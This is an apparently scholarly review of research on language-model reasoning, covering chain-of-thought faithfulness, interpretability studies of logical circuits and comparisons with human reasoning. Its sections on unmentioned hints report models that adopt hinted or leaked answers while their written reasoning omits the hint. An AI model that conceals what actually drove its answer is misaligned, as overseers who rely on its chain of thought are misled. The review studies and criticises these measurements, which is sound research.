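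It isn't clear why irrelevant steps help. Writing them may give the model extra passes to work on the maze internally. If so, a model can need a chain of thought to reach the answer even though the content is nonsense, and the inferences it draws can be unrelated to what it writes.

In some other tasks, the content of the written steps clearly matters. The paper *emergent reasoning*, described earlier, found that changing a written intermediate result usually changed a small model's answer. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that models doing long multiplication and similar tasks could drop the words from their steps with little loss, keeping only the numbers and symbols. Storing the intermediate numbers in special non-text symbols also worked, and it worked better than ordinary text on five-digit multiplication. The steps seem to have served mainly to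 store results.

*State over Tokens* (2025) generalises this idea. It treats written steps as the state of a computation, which the model passes from one cycle to the next, and argues that what the steps mean in English is not a reliable indication of what they do in that computation. On this view, a reader can misunderstand a chain of thought even when every step is needed to reach the answer.

### Giving the model the answer

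In *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether models depend more on answers or on reasoning. They used the 158 text problems of RoR-Bench, the collection of school-level problems with altered conditions, and varied how much of the solution the prompt revealed. The table shows the average accuracy of the five models given every version of the test.

| What the prompt contained | Accuracy (%) |
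|---|---|
| Problem and correct answer | 89.5 |
| Problem and reasoning that includes the answer | 77.0 |
| The same reasoning with the answer masked | 57.8 |
| Reasoning without any sentence that reveals the answer | 46.5 |
| Problem only | 28.6 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that models are anchored to answers, and that much of their visible reasoning may be rationalisation after the fact. But their test heavily favours the answer. We would expect the correct answer to help more than the reasoning, because a model given the answer can score by copying it, whereas a model given the reasoning still has to finish the problem.

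The same results suggest that the models do use reasoning. After the researchers removed every sentence that revealed the answer, the remaining steps still raised accuracy by 18 points compared with giving the models only the problem. In another test, they paired the correct answer with the reasoning for the unaltered problem. Accuracy was 56.6%, compared with 89.5% for the correct answer alone, so the wrong reasoning often led the models away from an answer they could have copied. With the correct reasoning and a wrong answer, accuracy was 41.4%.

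The experiment does provide evidence about faithfulness. When the prompt gave the answer, the ten models tested in that condition acknowledged this in only 20% of their responses on average (range 7% to 40%). Someone reading the other responses would probably think the model had solved the problem unaided.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, measured this kind of omission more directly in 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong option. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured the option, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. If the model switched to the hinted option, a judge model read its chain of thought to see whether it acknowledged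 relying on the hint.

The judge found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of 10,276 such switches. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but the professor only 53.9% of the time and their own supposed earlier answer 35.5%.

These figures depend heavily on the classification method. A second classifier, which searched for key phrases before asking a panel of models, put the overall rate at 82.6%. For the professor hint, it found an acknowledgement in 97.3% of cases instead of 53.9%. A chain can mention the professor without saying that the professor's opinion decided the answer, and the two methods treat such cases differently.

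The wording of the hints matters too. In Young's tests, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints that changed its answer. Young reports that in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which introduced the six types of hint, the same model acknowledged only 39% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made the models more likely to mention them.

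Some switches may also have had nothing to do with the hint. A sixth hint, which added no text and only moved the wrong option to first place, produced 186 switches, compared with 650 for the hint about an earlier answer. If about 186 of those 650 would have happened anyway, there was no influence to acknowledge in those cases, and the acknowledgement rate for the rest could be as high as 50% instead of 35.5%. This rough estimate suggests that the lowest figure is partly an artefact of counting switches that the hint didn't cause.

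Most of these questions test knowledge, but there is some evidence from logic. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 hints on 445 logic puzzles, and that the model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A shortcut in a benchmark is like a helpful hint, because it also leads to the right answer. If other models behave the same way, reading their chains of thought will rarely reveal that they used a shortcut.

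### What an omission shows

A model may have made inferences even if its written reasoning omits something that influenced its answer. Similarly, a student who notices which option the professor favours may work through the problem with that option in mind, then write down the argument without mentioning the professor. The argument doesn't fully explain why the student chose the option, but it may have contributed to the choice.

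Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tested whether this happens in models. In three small models, at least 80% of the chains failed to mention a hint that had changed the answer. The researchers then separated two ways in which the hint could have acted. Let p be the probability the model gives to the hinted option:

direct effect = p(question with hint, original steps) − p(original question, original steps)

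indirect effect = p(original question, steps written with hint) − p(original question, original steps)

The indirect effect measures how far the steps push the model towards the hinted option when the hint is removed. For the professor hint, this effect was above zero for every model and task, even though the steps never mentioned the professor. Part of the hint's influence therefore passed through the steps.

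This is good evidence that the text affected the final answer, but weaker evidence that the reasoning in it did. Models sometimes stated their answer within the chain, and a model can copy its final answer from a line such as "so the answer is B". Comparing chains with and without such statements would show how much the other steps contributed.

Zaman and Srivastava also argue that a single chain may leave out the hint simply because it is a compressed account. From 128 sampled chains per question, they estimated the chance that at least one chain in 16 would mention the professor's hint. The chance was nearly 90% for Google's Gemma 3 4B, but below 50% for the other two models. A model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its chains would reach 89%, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. So Gemma can mention the hint, but someone who reads one chain would still usually not see it mentioned.

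They point out that more samples hardly helped with two subtler hints, which they take as evidence against this reading. But a model that mentions a hint in 0.5% of its chains would have only an 8% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 samples, so chance could also produce a nearly flat line. Their judge model was also unreliable, finding only 31% of the real mentions, though the main results held when they kept only chains that contained none of the hint's words.

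Results also depend on whether researchers examine the models' thinking or their final replies. In Young's study, a keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only 28.6% of their final replies. Young describes this as suppression, though a short reply will naturally leave out much of the thinking before it. Outsiders have much less evidence when they can see only the reply, as Wu and colleagues found with OpenAI's and Google's models.

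### Grading the process

Nwadike and colleagues recommend that researchers stop treating answer accuracy as evidence of reasoning and also report the quality of the steps. They distinguish three levels of evidence. Level 0 studies report only answers, level 1 studies also present the chains of thought but don't test them, and level 2 studies check whether the steps are valid.

They propose two measures for level 2. The step validity rate is the average share of valid steps per problem, and the verified solution rate is the share of problems in which every step is valid. The chain about Fae scores two thirds on the first measure and zero on the second, although Saparov and He would have counted it as a correct proof. The strict measure is better for finding unsound reasoning, but the lenient one is fairer when a model makes a mistake and recovers.

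The maze experiments support the warning about level 1, since the models trained on swapped records wrote orderly but meaningless searches. The experiments also show a limit of level 2. Those models would have a verified solution rate of zero, yet they solved most new mazes of the kind they had trained on. A low rate shows that the written steps are unsound, but the model may still have worked out the answer in some other way.

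Validity is also much easier to check in a formal language than in ordinary prose. Nwadike and colleagues accept a judge model as a fallback but consider its evidence weaker. It may be much weaker, since Young's two classifiers differed by 43 points on the professor hint, although they were used to assess acknowledgement rather than validity.

Nwadike and colleagues suggest testing whether the steps are needed by changing one that should affect the answer and measuring how often the answer changes as expected. This would detect chains that have no effect on the answer. But a model that notices the planted error and corrects it would score worse than one that copies it, so the researchers should record whether the model makes such corrections. A model could also score well by copying only the last line, so the changes need to come early in the chain.

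Another proposal, from Nwadike and colleagues, is to limit how much a model may write and average its accuracy over several limits, which is meant to reward models that stop early on easy problems and continue on hard ones. However, a model that recalls the answer or spots a shortcut needs hardly any steps, so it would also score very well. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which answered most LSAT questions correctly with their thinking switched off, would score highly too, and we couldn't tell why from their scores.

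Comparing the length of the chain with the difficulty of the problem is more informative, at least when researchers can measure difficulty independently. In one of Valmeekam and colleagues' models, the rank correlation between search length and maze difficulty was 0.98 on familiar mazes and 0.02 on unfamiliar ones. The model seemed to adjust the length of its search to the difficulty only on mazes like those it was trained on.

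Nwadike and colleagues want benchmarks to come with a checker and a generator that can produce new problems. With a checker, logic scores would routinely include the validity of proofs, as in ProofGrid. A generator protects against stored answers, but a model can still exploit regularities in the generated problems, as with SimpleLogic. A high proof score would therefore be more convincing on problems from a second generator.

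## What happens inside the model

A written chain of thought may leave out how a model reached its answer, and a one-word answer has no steps to check. When a developer publishes the model itself, researchers can examine its computation directly and look for the intermediate conclusions that applying a rule should produce.

### Reading, removing and swapping parts

A language model keeps a long list of numbers, called an internal state, for each token of its input. The model updates these states layer by layer (Qwen3-8B has 36 layers). In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small network called an MLP transforms each token's state separately. After the last layer, the state of the final token determines what the model writes next.

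Researchers use three main methods to study these states. One is probing with simple classifiers, as Xie and colleagues did with models trained on Knights and Knaves puzzles. If a classifier can correctly predict from a state whether Amy is in front of Carl in new problems, the state contains that information, but the model may not be using it. Maltoni and Ferrara (2026) note in *Deductive Logic in Language Models* that critics fault probing for revealing correlations instead of causes.

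Ablation tests whether a model needs a particular part. Researchers set the part's output to zero, or replace it with an average, and measure how much worse the model performs. A drop in performance shows that the part matters but not what it does, since the model could also fail because it needs that part to process the question, not to reason about it.

Activation patching copies a state from one run of the model into another to test whether that state causes the answer. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give an example. A is true, B is false, and C is defined as (not A or not B). Because B is false, "not B" is true, so C is true. If B becomes true, both halves of the definition are false and so is C. Patching then takes four steps:

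1. Run the original problem and save the internal states.
2. Run the altered problem, which the model should answer with "False".
3. Run the altered problem again, but replace the state of one token at one layer with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the answer moves back towards "True".

The measure is the probability difference (PD), and the effect of the patch is the shift in it (dPD):

PD = P(correct answer) − P(opposite answer)

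dPD = PD with the patch − PD without it

"Correct" here means correct for the original problem. As an invented example, suppose the original answer is "True", and on the altered problem the model gives "True" a probability of 10% and "False" 90%, so PD is −0.8. If the patch changes these to 70% and 30%, PD becomes 0.4 and the shift is 1.2. For ablation, the shift is measured against an undisturbed run of the original problem, so a removal that hurts performance gives a negative shift.

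Some large shifts are uninformative. Patching the value of B before the first layer undoes the edit, and patching the final token after the last layer copies the finished answer. Any model that solves both problems will show these effects, whatever its method, so the useful evidence comes from the layers in between.

### Propositional logic in stages

Chen and colleagues built 20,000 such pairs from 11 rules of propositional logic, including double negation and De Morgan's laws. About half the problems take one step. The others take two. For example, if A is true, B is false, C is (A and B), and D is true, is (C or D) true? The team tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which had to answer with one word.

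The researchers averaged out the facts, the logical expression or the question at each layer in turn. Removing the facts did the most damage in the early layers, removing the expression in the middle layers, and removing the question in the late layers. The order was the same in all four models, even when the prompt put the facts last, although the stages moved closer together in that case. The order therefore does not simply follow the layout of the prompt.

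Patching showed that the influence on the answer was concentrated in the tokens that end each part, such as the truth value in "B is False". The truth values also kept some influence in the late layers, and this influence tended to be greater for rules that were harder for a model (average correlation of 0.45).

Some attention heads seemed to specialise in marking boundaries, moving information within a part of the prompt or looking up truth values. Removing the top-ranked heads of all three kinds lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 94.8% to as little as 53.0%, while removing other heads hardly changed its probability difference. The evidence from the other model families is weaker. Removing heads outside the three groups also harmed Mistral's performance, and Llama solved only 60% of the test problems even with all its heads intact.

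Patching needs a right answer in both runs, so Chen and colleagues analysed only the pairs that a model got right both times. The table gives the percentages.

| Model | Originals right, facts first | Both right, facts first | Originals right, facts last | Both right, facts last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87.0 | 75.4 | 74.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4 | 76.6 | 74.4 | 52.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 38.4 | 60.3 | 37.0 |
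| Mistral 7B | 65.1 | 35.1 | 66.7 | 40.0 |

The analysis therefore covers between 35% and 77% of the pairs, and Chen and colleagues say their claims apply only to successful reasoning. For Llama and Mistral, it is doubtful that even these pairs show successful reasoning, because a model guessing at random would get both versions right a quarter of the time.

The stages also don't explain when models succeed. Qwen3-8B went through the same stages in both prompt orders, yet its accuracy was 13 points lower when the facts came last. Qwen3-14B got every De Morgan problem right in both orders, but only about half of those based on contradiction, the rule that "A and not A" is false whatever A is. We would not expect such a gap from a model with one general procedure for evaluating expressions.

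Another weakness is that the model can skip the first step in some of the two-step problems. In the example above, D is true, so (C or D) is true whatever C is. The same shortcut works in all three two-step examples that the study prints. If truth values are evenly mixed, a model that repeats the value of D will be right three quarters of the time. Such a model would also have to read the facts before answering, so its layers might show much the same stages. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish what the MLPs compute, including whether they perform logical operations such as "and" and "or". The study is good evidence about where and when the models use information, but weaker evidence about the rule they apply to it.

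### Syllogisms by elimination

A circuit is a small set of a model's parts that together do a particular job. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) looked for the circuit that GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, uses to complete "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". They counted an answer as right if the model gave C a higher probability than B.

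They broke the link between the premises by changing the second B to another letter, then used patching to find which heads responded. The circuit they describe works as follows:

1. Early heads push the model towards B, because B followed "A are" the first time.
2. Other heads detect that B occurs twice.
3. A head in layer 11 uses this to suppress B.
4. Later heads copy C to the end of the text, and C becomes the more likely answer.

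Ablation supported this account. Removing the circuit's heads lowered performance, and keeping them while removing all the other heads restored it. Both results held when the researchers replaced the letters with numbers, or "All … are" with "Each … is".

But the circuit finds C by eliminating the repeated term, which is not the same as checking that C follows. In "All cats are animals. Some animals are dogs. Therefore, all cats are", eliminating "animals" would lead to "dogs", which is invalid. When Kim and colleagues extended the test to other kinds of syllogism, they used only the 15 unconditionally valid forms, so their results don't show whether the circuit can tell valid arguments from invalid ones.

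Even among those forms, the circuit was both necessary and sufficient only for the four on which the model scored at least 60%. On eight of the others, the model scored below 50%, so it usually chose the wrong term.

When the premises used real words but were false, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond", the circuit's heads were still necessary but no longer sufficient. Kim and colleagues suggest that world knowledge in other heads contaminates the reasoning. However, if those heads only interfered, removing them should have helped. It seems more likely that the model needed some of them to reach "blond". Another of the team's tests does point to world knowledge. Replacing the subject ("pilots"), which shouldn't matter, weakened the model's preference for the right answer when the terms were words but not when they were letters, although the effect varied widely between examples.

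### Heads that choose the next step

Most reasoning models write out their steps, so they have to choose each step as well as the answer. *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) studied this in four models with 4 to about 14 billion parameters. The models wrote their deductions in a semi-symbolic format that named the premises and the rule used at each step. Most of the text was easy for the models to predict. Their predictions were uncertain mainly when they had to choose a premise, decide whether to add another, or choose a rule.

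The researchers made pairs of problems that called for different choices at these points, then patched one head at a time. The heads that read facts and rules were mostly in earlier layers, and those that made the choices were in later ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, restoring one head raised the probability of the right rule by more than 30 percentage points.

The researchers then switched off the most important heads, about 3% of the total. The share of correct steps fell to almost zero in every model, far lower than when they switched off the same number of randomly chosen heads. The heads also mattered on benchmarks that the researchers had not used to find them. Microsoft's Phi-4 fell to 44.6% on PrOntoQA and 29.2% on ProofWriter, close to the 50% and 33% expected from guessing. It still wrote in the required format, so formatting errors alone don't explain the drop.

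These heads also matter for tasks other than logic. In their introduction, Nguyen and colleagues describe the effect of removing them on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, as slight, but in their results they report a substantially larger loss than from removing random heads. Heads that find the relevant item in a prompt would be useful for both tasks. Because the logic tests all used the same semi-symbolic format, we can't tell whether a model relies on the same heads when it reasons in ordinary prose.

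### What English and symbolic proofs share

In *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, Fang, Thai and Lei (2026) compared a model's internal states while it processed the same proof in English and in symbols, rather than looking for particular attention heads. They used canonical correlation analysis, a statistical method, to find the directions in which the two sets of states varied together. A direction is a pattern of change in the numbers that make up a state, and a subspace is the set of states that a few directions can produce. They kept 32 directions and hypothesised that these captured logic independently of wording.

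To test this, they pushed the model's state further into the subspace while it wrote its reasoning:

new state = h + λ × |h| × (Ph / |Ph|)

Here h is the original state, Ph is the part of h in the subspace, the bars denote length, and λ sets the strength of the push. Across five models and four tests, accuracy rose by 1.6 to 11 points compared with ordinary step-by-step answers. Pushing in random directions gave no consistent gain, and pushing the opposite way caused sharp drops, at least on PrOntoQA with Llama 3.1 8B.

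The subspace also helped on less artificial problems. A subspace derived from PrOntoQA proofs raised Llama's score on ReClor from 53.4% to 56.6% and gave gains of about three to four points on LogiQA 2.0. It barely changed the score on HellaSwag, the commonsense test.

This is good evidence that the directions affect something useful for reasoning benchmarks, but it's less clear that they affect logic. An English proof about Tweety and its symbolic version both mention Tweety, so a search for what they share will find names as well as inferences. In fact, names and concepts lay more strongly in the subspace than words such as "not" and "all" did. The steering also cut an average of about ten steps from the chains of thought that had led to wrong answers. Since a response with no answer after 1,024 tokens counted as wrong, part of the gain may come from the model getting stuck in loops less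 often.

We also can't tell much from the subspace about whether a given chain is right. When Fang and colleagues ranked chains by how strongly each lay in it, a correct chain ranked above an incorrect one about 65% of the time at best, compared with 50% by chance.

### A circuit that chains rules

Researchers can describe a circuit more fully in a small model they have trained themselves. Maltoni and Ferrara gave their models five rules, such as K → F, C → D, B → C, A → B and D → E, and asked whether A → E follows. About 469 billion problems of this type are possible, too many to memorise.

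A model with only two layers and no MLPs learnt the task when its training answers included the steps. It relied largely on induction heads, which locate an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and copy what came after it. After writing "A →", the model finds A → B among the premises and writes B. It then starts the next step from B, finds B → C, and continues until it reaches E or the chain breaks, when the last part of the circuit gives the verdict.

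This is a rule of inference in the sense that matters here, because it works for new combinations of symbols. It is also very narrow, since a circuit that matches identical symbols can follow A → B but would need another mechanism to handle "A only if B", which means the same. Models trained without the written steps did not learn the task unless an accidental bias in the problems gave them a shortcut.

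Maltoni and Ferrara point out that a small model's ability to learn such a circuit doesn't show that large models use it. They also argue that studies of large pretrained models often can't rule out that the patterns they find are sophisticated statistical shortcuts.

### Shortcuts inside the network

In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) found one model that computed intermediate results internally and another that took a shortcut. They trained versions of GPT-2 from scratch on short sums such as "a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5, c = 1 + d", where the model had to give the value of c without writing any steps. The task is arithmetic, but each step uses the result of the one before, as in a deduction.

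When the steps always came in order, the model solved every problem of up to five steps, the longest in its training. It also solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step ones.

The researchers then tested whether the model used the intermediate value of d, which is 15. They patched in states from a problem with different numbers that also made d equal to 15 (a = 4 + 1 and d = a + 10). From the third step onwards, the patch had little effect, but the effect was much larger when the new numbers changed d. The later layers therefore depended on the value of d and not on how the model had reached it, as we would expect if it was reasoning step by step.

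A model trained on data with the steps shuffled got only about 40% of five-step problems right. It seemed to add and subtract the numbers directly, without working out the intermediate results. This works for a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, because 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 gives the right answer, 9. It fails when a step subtracts a variable. If a = 1 + 2, b = 5 − a and c = 4 + b, the answer is 6, but a model that computes 5 − 1 + 2 + 4 gets 10.

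On five-step problems in the usual order, the shuffled model scored 92% when no step subtracted a variable, 20% when one did and 4% when two did. The step-by-step model's accuracy hardly varied with the number of such steps, even on seven-step problems, so subtracting a variable is not inherently too hard for a network of this size.

Large models showed a similar weakness when they had to answer without writing out steps. GPT-4o solved nearly all three-step problems with no subtracted variables, but only about 30% of those with two. Length can't explain the failure, because GPT-4o did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two. Lin and colleagues conclude that large models also rely on shortcuts when they reason without written steps. Their conclusion is plausible, but they could not examine GPT-4o's internal workings, and different internal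 methods could fail on the same problems. The result is also weak evidence about models that write out their steps.

### Combining two facts

Models are similarly uneven at recalling linked facts, as in the earlier question about Barack's wife. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) tested this with invented facts, so that the models couldn't have seen the answers. For example, a model learned that a made-up person's favourite programming language was Scala, then had to answer a question about that person's favourite language using what it already knew about Scala.

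In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, models did better than chance without writing any steps, which is strong evidence that they combined two facts internally. But they failed when both facts were invented. The paper suggests that models may store facts from their original training differently from those learned in fine-tuning.

*How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) reviews other work in which models often needed training on two-step questions as well as on the separate facts, and struggled to combine facts that had appeared in different paragraphs of the training text. A general rule for combining facts should not depend on where they appeared in that text. The models may well have such a rule but be unable to retrieve one of the facts at the layer where they need it, as Wang and colleagues found in their small models.

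### Recall or reasoning

A model may also be able to answer the same question either by reasoning or by recall. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) argues that one direction in a model's internal states controls the balance between the two. If so, finding a reasoning circuit in a model doesn't show that the model used it for a given benchmark question, because it could have recalled the answer instead.

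A later study, *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), accepts that a single direction can separate questions that call for reasoning from questions that call for facts. It examines whether the direction stays the same after further training, which matters because another group had kept it fixed while training a model by reinforcement learning. A simpler problem with using the direction as a detector is that the two kinds of question also differ in wording and subject, so the direction could separate them without showing how the model answered them. A better test would compare a model that had memorised the answers with one that had not, using the same questions for both.

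### Do circuits explain success on altered problems?

Ablation and patching show what a model does only on the problems researchers tested, so a circuit can be real but apply to a narrow range of problems. GPT-2's syllogism circuit is necessary for the form in which Kim and colleagues found it, but the model fails on most other forms. Similarly, a model can combine two facts in its layers but fail when both facts were added recently.

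To explain a benchmark score, researchers would have to show that models with the right internal structure also succeed on altered problems. Lin and colleagues come closest to showing this. Their step-by-step model handled longer problems and subtracted variables, while the model without that structure failed once variables were subtracted. But they compared two small models, trained differently, on arithmetic. According to Maltoni and Ferrara, *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* also found, in small models, that the clustering of internal states correlated with how well a model generalised.

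None of these studies takes a problem that a large model solves, rewords it so that the model fails, and traces where the two runs diverge. Chen and colleagues had to discard pairs with an error in either version, which made up 46% of the pairs for Qwen3-8B when the facts came last. Researchers could use patching on reworded problems, which have the same right answer in both versions, by copying the state that carries the intermediate conclusion from the successful run into the failed one. If the answer became correct, the model could use the conclusion but had failed to draw it from the new wording. If the answer stayed wrong, the error probably came from a later step.

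## Whether reasoning scores measure likeness to human reasoning

A model could apply a general procedure of inference to every problem and still reason unlike people, who often depart from the rules of logic. Cognitive alignment, or agreement between a model's reasoning and human reasoning, can mean that the model reaches the conclusions people usually reach, makes the same errors on the same problems, or takes similar steps to its answer. A model can resemble people in any of these ways without being logically correct, and vice versa.

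### A valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion

Consider the argument that all mammals can walk, whales are mammals, and therefore whales can walk.

1. By the first premise, everything in the class of mammals is also in the class of things that can walk.
2. By the second premise, whales are in the class of mammals.
3. Whales are therefore in the class of things that can walk.

The argument is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if both premises were. The first premise is false, but that doesn't affect the argument's validity.

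People find such arguments hard to judge. Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* that people are more likely to draw a conclusion that is true in the real world, whether or not it follows from the premises. Psychologists call this a content effect.

Suppose 60% of people wrongly say the conclusion about whales doesn't follow. A model that answers correctly then disagrees with most people. Another model might give the same wrong answer as most people but reach it by different steps. A person might work through the argument, notice the absurd result and reject it, while the model might answer without using the premises, relying only on the fact that whales can't walk.

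Easy problems hide these differences. If people and a model each get 95% of yes-or-no questions right and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the questions. Accuracy alone produces this agreement, so to see whether a model resembles people in other ways, we need questions that people often get wrong.

### Syllogisms that people get wrong

Eisape and colleagues made such a comparison with PaLM 2, a family of Google models from 2023. A syllogism has two premises that link three terms. Each premise takes one of four forms ("all", "some", "none" or "some are not") and can list its two terms in either order, which gives 8 × 8 = 64 combinations. In 27 of these, a conclusion follows about the two terms that no premise links directly, and in the other 37 the right answer is "nothing follows". The human data came from an earlier online experiment in which 139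 people answered all 64. The researchers used unrelated terms, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers, so that beliefs about the conclusion would have little effect on the answers.

On the 27 syllogisms with a valid conclusion, people were right about half the time and the best model about 75% of the time. The models mostly struggled with syllogisms that people also find hard, but the larger models solved some that most people miss.

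One of the hardest syllogisms has the premises that no artists are bakers and all bakers are chemists. Most people conclude that no artists are chemists. This doesn't follow, because an artist could be a chemist without being a baker. The correct conclusion is that some chemists are not artists, because the bakers are chemists but not artists (assuming that there are some bakers). Only 3% of people's answers were right, and PaLM 2 also did very badly at every size. When the premises went from artists to bakers and then from bakers to chemists, people also preferred conclusions that began with artists, although the order makes no logical difference. PaLM 2 had the same bias, somewhat more strongly.

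The researchers also compared the full spread of human answers with those of each model and of an ideal reasoner who always picks a valid conclusion. The ideal reasoner matched the human answers relatively poorly because it made none of people's errors. The second-largest PaLM 2 model matched them best, even though it was more accurate than people were. A model can therefore be fairly logical and still fairly humanlike, but correcting all its remaining errors would make it less like people on this measure.

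Eisape and colleagues conclude that the larger models are more logical than people. This conclusion depends on leaving out 37 of the 64 syllogisms, those from which nothing follows, on which the models' accuracy was close to zero. Over all 64, the best model would score about 32%, and people would match that if they got 18% of those 37 right. People are also reluctant to answer "nothing follows", but much less so than the models. The models may have been able to do better, since the step-by-step prompt made the problem worse and another way of asking could draw out the answer.

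Similar average scores can come from different abilities. Meta's Llama 2 models were about as accurate as people on syllogisms overall, but they struggled with some that people find easy, such as those with the premises "some A are B" and "all B are C".

People and language models can make the same error for different reasons. According to one theory, people picture a few individuals who fit the premises and draw their conclusion from that picture. Someone who pictures three artists, and three bakers who are also chemists, may not think to add an artist who is a chemist. PaLM 2 learnt from text that people wrote, so it may have picked up the same wrong conclusion from arguments in that text without picturing anything.

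Because the terms were unrelated, this comparison provides little evidence about content effects. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) reports them in several kinds of logical problem, including syllogisms. A content effect makes a model more like people but less accurate at logic, so it is evidence for cognitive alignment and against internalised rules of inference. A benchmark can't detect the effect if all its valid conclusions are believable, because belief and logic then lead to the same answers.

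### Formal and everyday inference

People who misjudge the whale argument have made a mistake. In other cases, people reject a formally valid inference for good reasons, or accept an invalid one. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, tested models on 200 short inferences of ten types. Each inference had one label for whether it is valid in standard formal logic and another for whether it is acceptable in everyday reasoning. The labels disagreed for six of the ten types, including these:

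- From a duty to tell the truth, we can formally infer a duty to tell the truth or lie, because "A" implies "A or B". In everyday talk this sounds absurd, since it seems to make lying an acceptable way to do one's duty.
- From the fact that 2 + 2 is not 5, we can formally infer that if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside. Classical logic counts every "if" statement with a false condition as true.
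- From "you may have cake or fruit", people infer that they may have cake. Standard logic doesn't allow this, because it counts the premise as true even if only fruit is permitted.

The models had to say whether the conclusion followed, with "yes", "no" or "undetermined". The alignment rate is the share of answers that match the everyday label:

alignment rate = (1/N) × Σ 1[ŷᵢ = eᵢ]

Here N is the number of inferences, ŷᵢ is the model's answer to inference i, and eᵢ is that inference's everyday label. The bracketed term is 1 if the answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.

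The next table gives the results in per cent. The first two columns of figures are alignment rates for the types on which the labels disagree. The last two show how often each model's answers to all 200 inferences match the everyday labels and then the formal ones, calculated from the published results. The first four models are reasoning models, and the other three were prompted to write a chain of thought.

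| Model | Valid but unacceptable | Acceptable but invalid | All, everyday labels | All, formal labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.3 | 25.0 | 50.7 | 87.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.5 | 12.1 | 45.3 | 90.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think | 22.5 | 34.6 | 58.4 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 2.5 | 40.0 | 56.5 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.3 | 25.0 | 92.9 | 78.2 | 53.8 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct | 42.5 | 47.9 | 67.7 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3 Instruct | 66.7 | 55.4 | 74.5 | 58.3 |

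The reasoning models usually accepted inferences that are logically valid but unacceptable in everyday talk. They matched everyday judgements on only 2.5% to 22.5% of these inferences, but on 100% of those where validity and everyday acceptability agreed. The models' ranking also reverses when the same answers are scored against everyday judgements instead of logic. gpt-oss-120b is the most logical model and the least like everyday reasoners, while Llama 3.3 is the least logical and the most like them. The Olmo models share a base model, as do the Qwen3 models, so the differences within each pair probably come from later training. Training on mathematics and similar tasks may well favour the formal reading.

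The everyday labels are the study's weak point. They come from well-known examples in logic and linguistics, and Ozeki and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check the labels against human judgements of the individual items. The formal labels are also open to dispute. A speaker who offers "cake or fruit" normally means that the listener can choose, so a model that reads the offer as a purely logical "or" has arguably misunderstood the English.

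Asking whether one statement follows from another may also invite a formal answer. When the prompt asked what people would naturally infer, Olmo 3.1 Think's agreement with the everyday labels on the six disputed types rose from 31% to 75%, and Qwen3 Thinking's rose from 28% to 76%. The two gpt-oss models reached only about 50%. When the prompt asked for strict formal logic, all four gave the formal answer more than 92% of the time. The everyday instruction had a large effect on two of the models, although Ozeki and colleagues stress how limited its effect was. Much of those two models' low agreement with the everyday labels seems to come from their default reading of the question.

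### Comparing the steps

Agreement on answers leaves open whether the steps are alike. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought as a Lens*, propose an Alignment Score that compares a model's chain of thought with a reference chain:

1. For each pair of steps in the chain, a separate language model estimates the probability that one step entails the other, contradicts it or does neither.
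2. The uncertainty of each estimate is its entropy, H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, where the pₖ are the three probabilities.
3. The entropies for all the pairs, scaled to add up to 1, form a profile of the chain. The reference chain gets a profile in the same way.
4. The score is (1 − D) × 100, where D measures how far apart the two profiles are and is 0 if they are identical.

Entropy measures how certain a relation is, but not which relation. If the probabilities are 98%, 1% and 1%, H is about 0.16 whether the 98% belongs to entailment or to contradiction. A chain whose steps contradict one another could therefore get the same score as one whose steps follow logically.

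It's also doubtful that the score measures likeness to human reasoning. Wang and colleagues describe the reference chains as human-preferred, but GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them. A language model then screened the chains for quality, and the researchers checked the result but collected no preference labels from other people. They also showed the tested model a reference chain in the prompt and instructed it to solve a new problem in the same style, with the same number of steps. The score may therefore partly measure how well one model imitates another.

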